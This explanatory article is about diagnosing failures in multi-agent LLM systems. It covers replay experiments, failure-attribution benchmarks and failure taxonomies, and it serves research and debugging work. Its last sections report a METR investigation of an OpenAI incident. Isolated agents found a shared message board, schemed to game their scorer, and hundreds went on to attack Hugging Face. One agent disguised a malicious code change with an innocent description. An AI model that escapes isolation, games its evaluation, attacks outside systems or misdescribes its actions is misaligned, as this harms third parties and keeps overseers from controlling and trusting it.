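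Suppose the pipeline blames pricing in 9 of 10 replays of the original run, 3 of 10 with a neutral brief, 7 of 10 with the counts restored to the report, and 1 of 10 with both changes. The drop from nine to three is unlikely to be chance, so the neutral brief probably helped. The drop from nine to seven could easily be chance, so ten replays can't show whether restoring the counts helped. Testing both changes together is useful because either fault might be enough to cause the failure. If so, fixing only one would change nothing, and the builder could wrongly conclude that neither fault matters.

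Asking the orchestrator what went wrong is faster but much less reliable. Garg had four subagents working on a codebase, suspected that four was too many, and asked the orchestrator to criticise its own delegation. It replied that the most overhead came from its status checks, which had twice copied tens of thousands of tokens of a subagent's raw transcript into its context. The logs confirmed the copying, but Garg had no record of the tokens each call used and so treats the orchestrator's ranking as a hypothesis.

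Encouragingly, the orchestrator looked beyond the cause that Garg suggested. But a model explaining its own failure may attribute the failure to whatever is prominent in its context, and an orchestrator that had assumed pricing was at fault may not identify that assumption as a choice it made.

After discovering that subagents didn't inherit skills, Garg considered requiring human approval before the orchestrator launched any subagent, but had no evidence that a missing approval step had caused the problem. The fix was instead to have the orchestrator point each subagent to the skill files it needed. A builder who traces a bad answer to one added assumption can likewise change how the orchestrator writes briefs before introducing another layer of agents.

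### Finding the responsible agent and step automatically

Reading long logs takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for a failure's source, a task they call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human experts identified the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

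The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let *Z(τ)* be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾* be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

*Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0*

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This rule suits framings quite well. In the sign-ups case, a better synthesis might have corrected the answer, but under this rule the mistake would be the orchestrator's division of the work or its briefs, because those came first.

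Applying the rule took three experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. They judged from the logs what a correction would have changed, which is weaker evidence than replaying the runs.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

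| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o find the agent, but it did worse than guessing at finding the step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods had close to zero step accuracy on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

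The verdicts were more useful taken together. In the one hand-built system, all three methods attributed failures most often to the web-browsing agent, and so did the experts. A builder with 50 failures could use such a method to decide which agent to examine first, even though many of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

Newer methods are more accurate. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces EMFA, which models how errors spread through a run. Among the methods compared in October 2026, EMFA had the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but step accuracy remained well below agent accuracy for every method.

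*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an attribution method can identify the right agent but the wrong turn. A builder who learns only that the orchestrator was at fault still doesn't know whether to fix the division of the work, the briefs or the synthesis.

Who&When Pro, a larger dataset, has better evidence for its labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as containing 12,326 failed runs. The dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which change caused the failure. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable verdicts.

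A builder could use the same procedure to study framings by taking a run that found the broken counter and replacing its neutral brief with a slanted one. Keeping only the runs that then failed would produce good examples for testing an attribution method, but it would discard the runs that succeeded despite the slant. To measure how often a slanted brief leads to failure, the builder has to keep every run, as in the paired test.

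Attribution is also harder when nobody knows the right answer. *BLADE* (2026), which audits how agents use information, withholds the correct answer from every method it tests. A builder who only suspects that something went wrong usually doesn't have it either. In the sign-ups case, a model that reads the log without knowing about the counter has little more information than the orchestrator had, and may find nothing wrong with a question about pricing. But in *MAESTRO*, models sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure even when they received the correct answer and the same definitions.

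### What the catalogues of failures include

Once a builder has traced several failures, sorting them into types shows which faults recur. The best-known scheme, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), has 14 types of failure in three categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it from a close reading of 150 logs, then applied it to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

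| Category | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a completed step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
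| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the failures identified, so they don't show how often a run fails. Human experts applying the scheme agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model labeled the full set, and its agreement with the experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

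None of the 14 types covers framings. The subagents that studied pricing followed their instructions, stayed on task and acted on their own reasoning. An annotator might record that the orchestrator failed to ask the user for clarification, or that nobody checked the answer properly. Both findings would be fair, but neither would lead the builder to the assumption in the briefs. The low figure for withheld information is not reassuring either, because a subagent that reports percentages instead of counts may not appear to withhold anything.

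*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar gap when it sorted three forecasting failures into these types. In one, the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found real evidence, which fits inadequate checking. In another, criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view, which fits a breakdown between agents. In the third, agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint. Anchoring is closely related to framing, and this failure did not fit any type cleanly.

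The shares in the table may not apply to pipelines with separate contexts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process and don't occur when each agent has its own context. Those three types make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. An orchestrated pipeline falls between these cases because its subagents have their own contexts but share an orchestrator.

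*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scheme that does include framings. The study examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents talked over several rounds, and its list of failures includes agents that "preserve a wrong framing across rounds". Most failures came from not correcting errors and from the way groups reached a decision, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared only after the agents saw each other's answers, which supports having subagents write their reports before they read anyone else's. But the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a group starts with a wrong framing and recovers.

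A builder can adapt either scheme to framings by adding a label for a cause or category that an agent introduced without evidence, and by recording the handoff where it first appeared.

### A belief shared by 1,200 agents

The most detailed public record of a mistaken belief among working agents comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to share a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

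Some agents took on the role of orchestrators, with briefs, handoffs and status reports, though OpenAI hadn't designed this as a pipeline. Each agent had a task from a cybersecurity benchmark, and many were impossible by mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scoring program expected. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained its answer in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

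The agent that started the board handed its work to a successor about ten hours later. It shared a dossier of its findings and said the known answer was useless because the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the agents' term for the check they imagined. The successor accepted this and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. METR believes projects to get around the imagined check made up most of the board's activity until the attack on Hugging Face began.

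The agents also spread the premise through the word "poisoned", which they used for any agent that had seen the answer to its task, because they assumed the scorer would find this in its transcript. Other agents then used the label to recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' tasks, arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. One agent with much of its budget left agreed, reasoning that the value of its run was "maybe already near zero". It considered whether to make the sacrifice, but in the reasoning METR quotes, it didn't question whether the scorer checked transcripts for this.

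Agents did correct other false beliefs on the board. When some agents' working environments unexpectedly reset, one theory was that memory errors were the cause. It lost support after other agents reported resets without heavy memory use. Another agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others quickly debunked the prediction when it failed. A later forecast also proved wrong, but only after it had led some agents to speed up their plans.

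The difference may be that agents could observe resets while they worked, whereas the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Agents therefore saw little evidence that could contradict a belief about the scorer, much as subagents that study only pricing see little that could contradict a belief about pricing. This is an inference from a few episodes, and METR didn't test it.

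One of the successor's own assignments shows a better way to pass on a guess. The successor asked the agents whether Hugging Face's systems had any connection to the programs in their tasks. It told them the two were probably separate and apparently asked them to report negative results too. The agents found no connection, and the successor seemed to drop the question, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

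### What the investigation can't settle

Hundreds of agents could have reached the same wrong belief from shared starting material, as five subagents can from one brief, rather than picking it up from the message board. Their original instructions already included a warning that they would fail if they used any other approach, and agents had got the idea from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts. About 95% of them also ran on the same model. The dossier and the assignments show agents passing the belief on, but not how many of the recipients already held it.

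A comparison group would have helped show how much the board contributed to the belief. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, but METR's transcripts cover only those that used the board. If agents that never found the board held the belief equally often, the board would have contributed little to it, though agents would still have used the board to organise the work that followed.

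The record also has gaps. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. The transcripts didn't give the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They tried to trace 100 random messages to the actions that produced them and succeeded with 93. This is a good result for logs that weren't designed for tracing, but it took an exhaustive search that message identifiers would have made unnecessary.

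The investigators also had far more text than they could read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective" of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

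An investigator can therefore pick up a framing from the logs. A model used to trace a bad answer should compare the user's request with the tool results before it reads the agents' explanations, for the same reason that a reviewer should see the evidence before the draft.

METR investigated this incident because it had gone badly wrong, and Garg wrote about a coding session because something in it felt wrong. Neither case can show how often agents pass on a mistaken belief, since nobody writes up the runs in which a subagent corrects its brief. They also can't show what would have happened under a different brief. In the OpenAI case, the obvious experiment is to run the same tasks with the original instructions and again with an added sentence explaining how the scoring really worked. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident.
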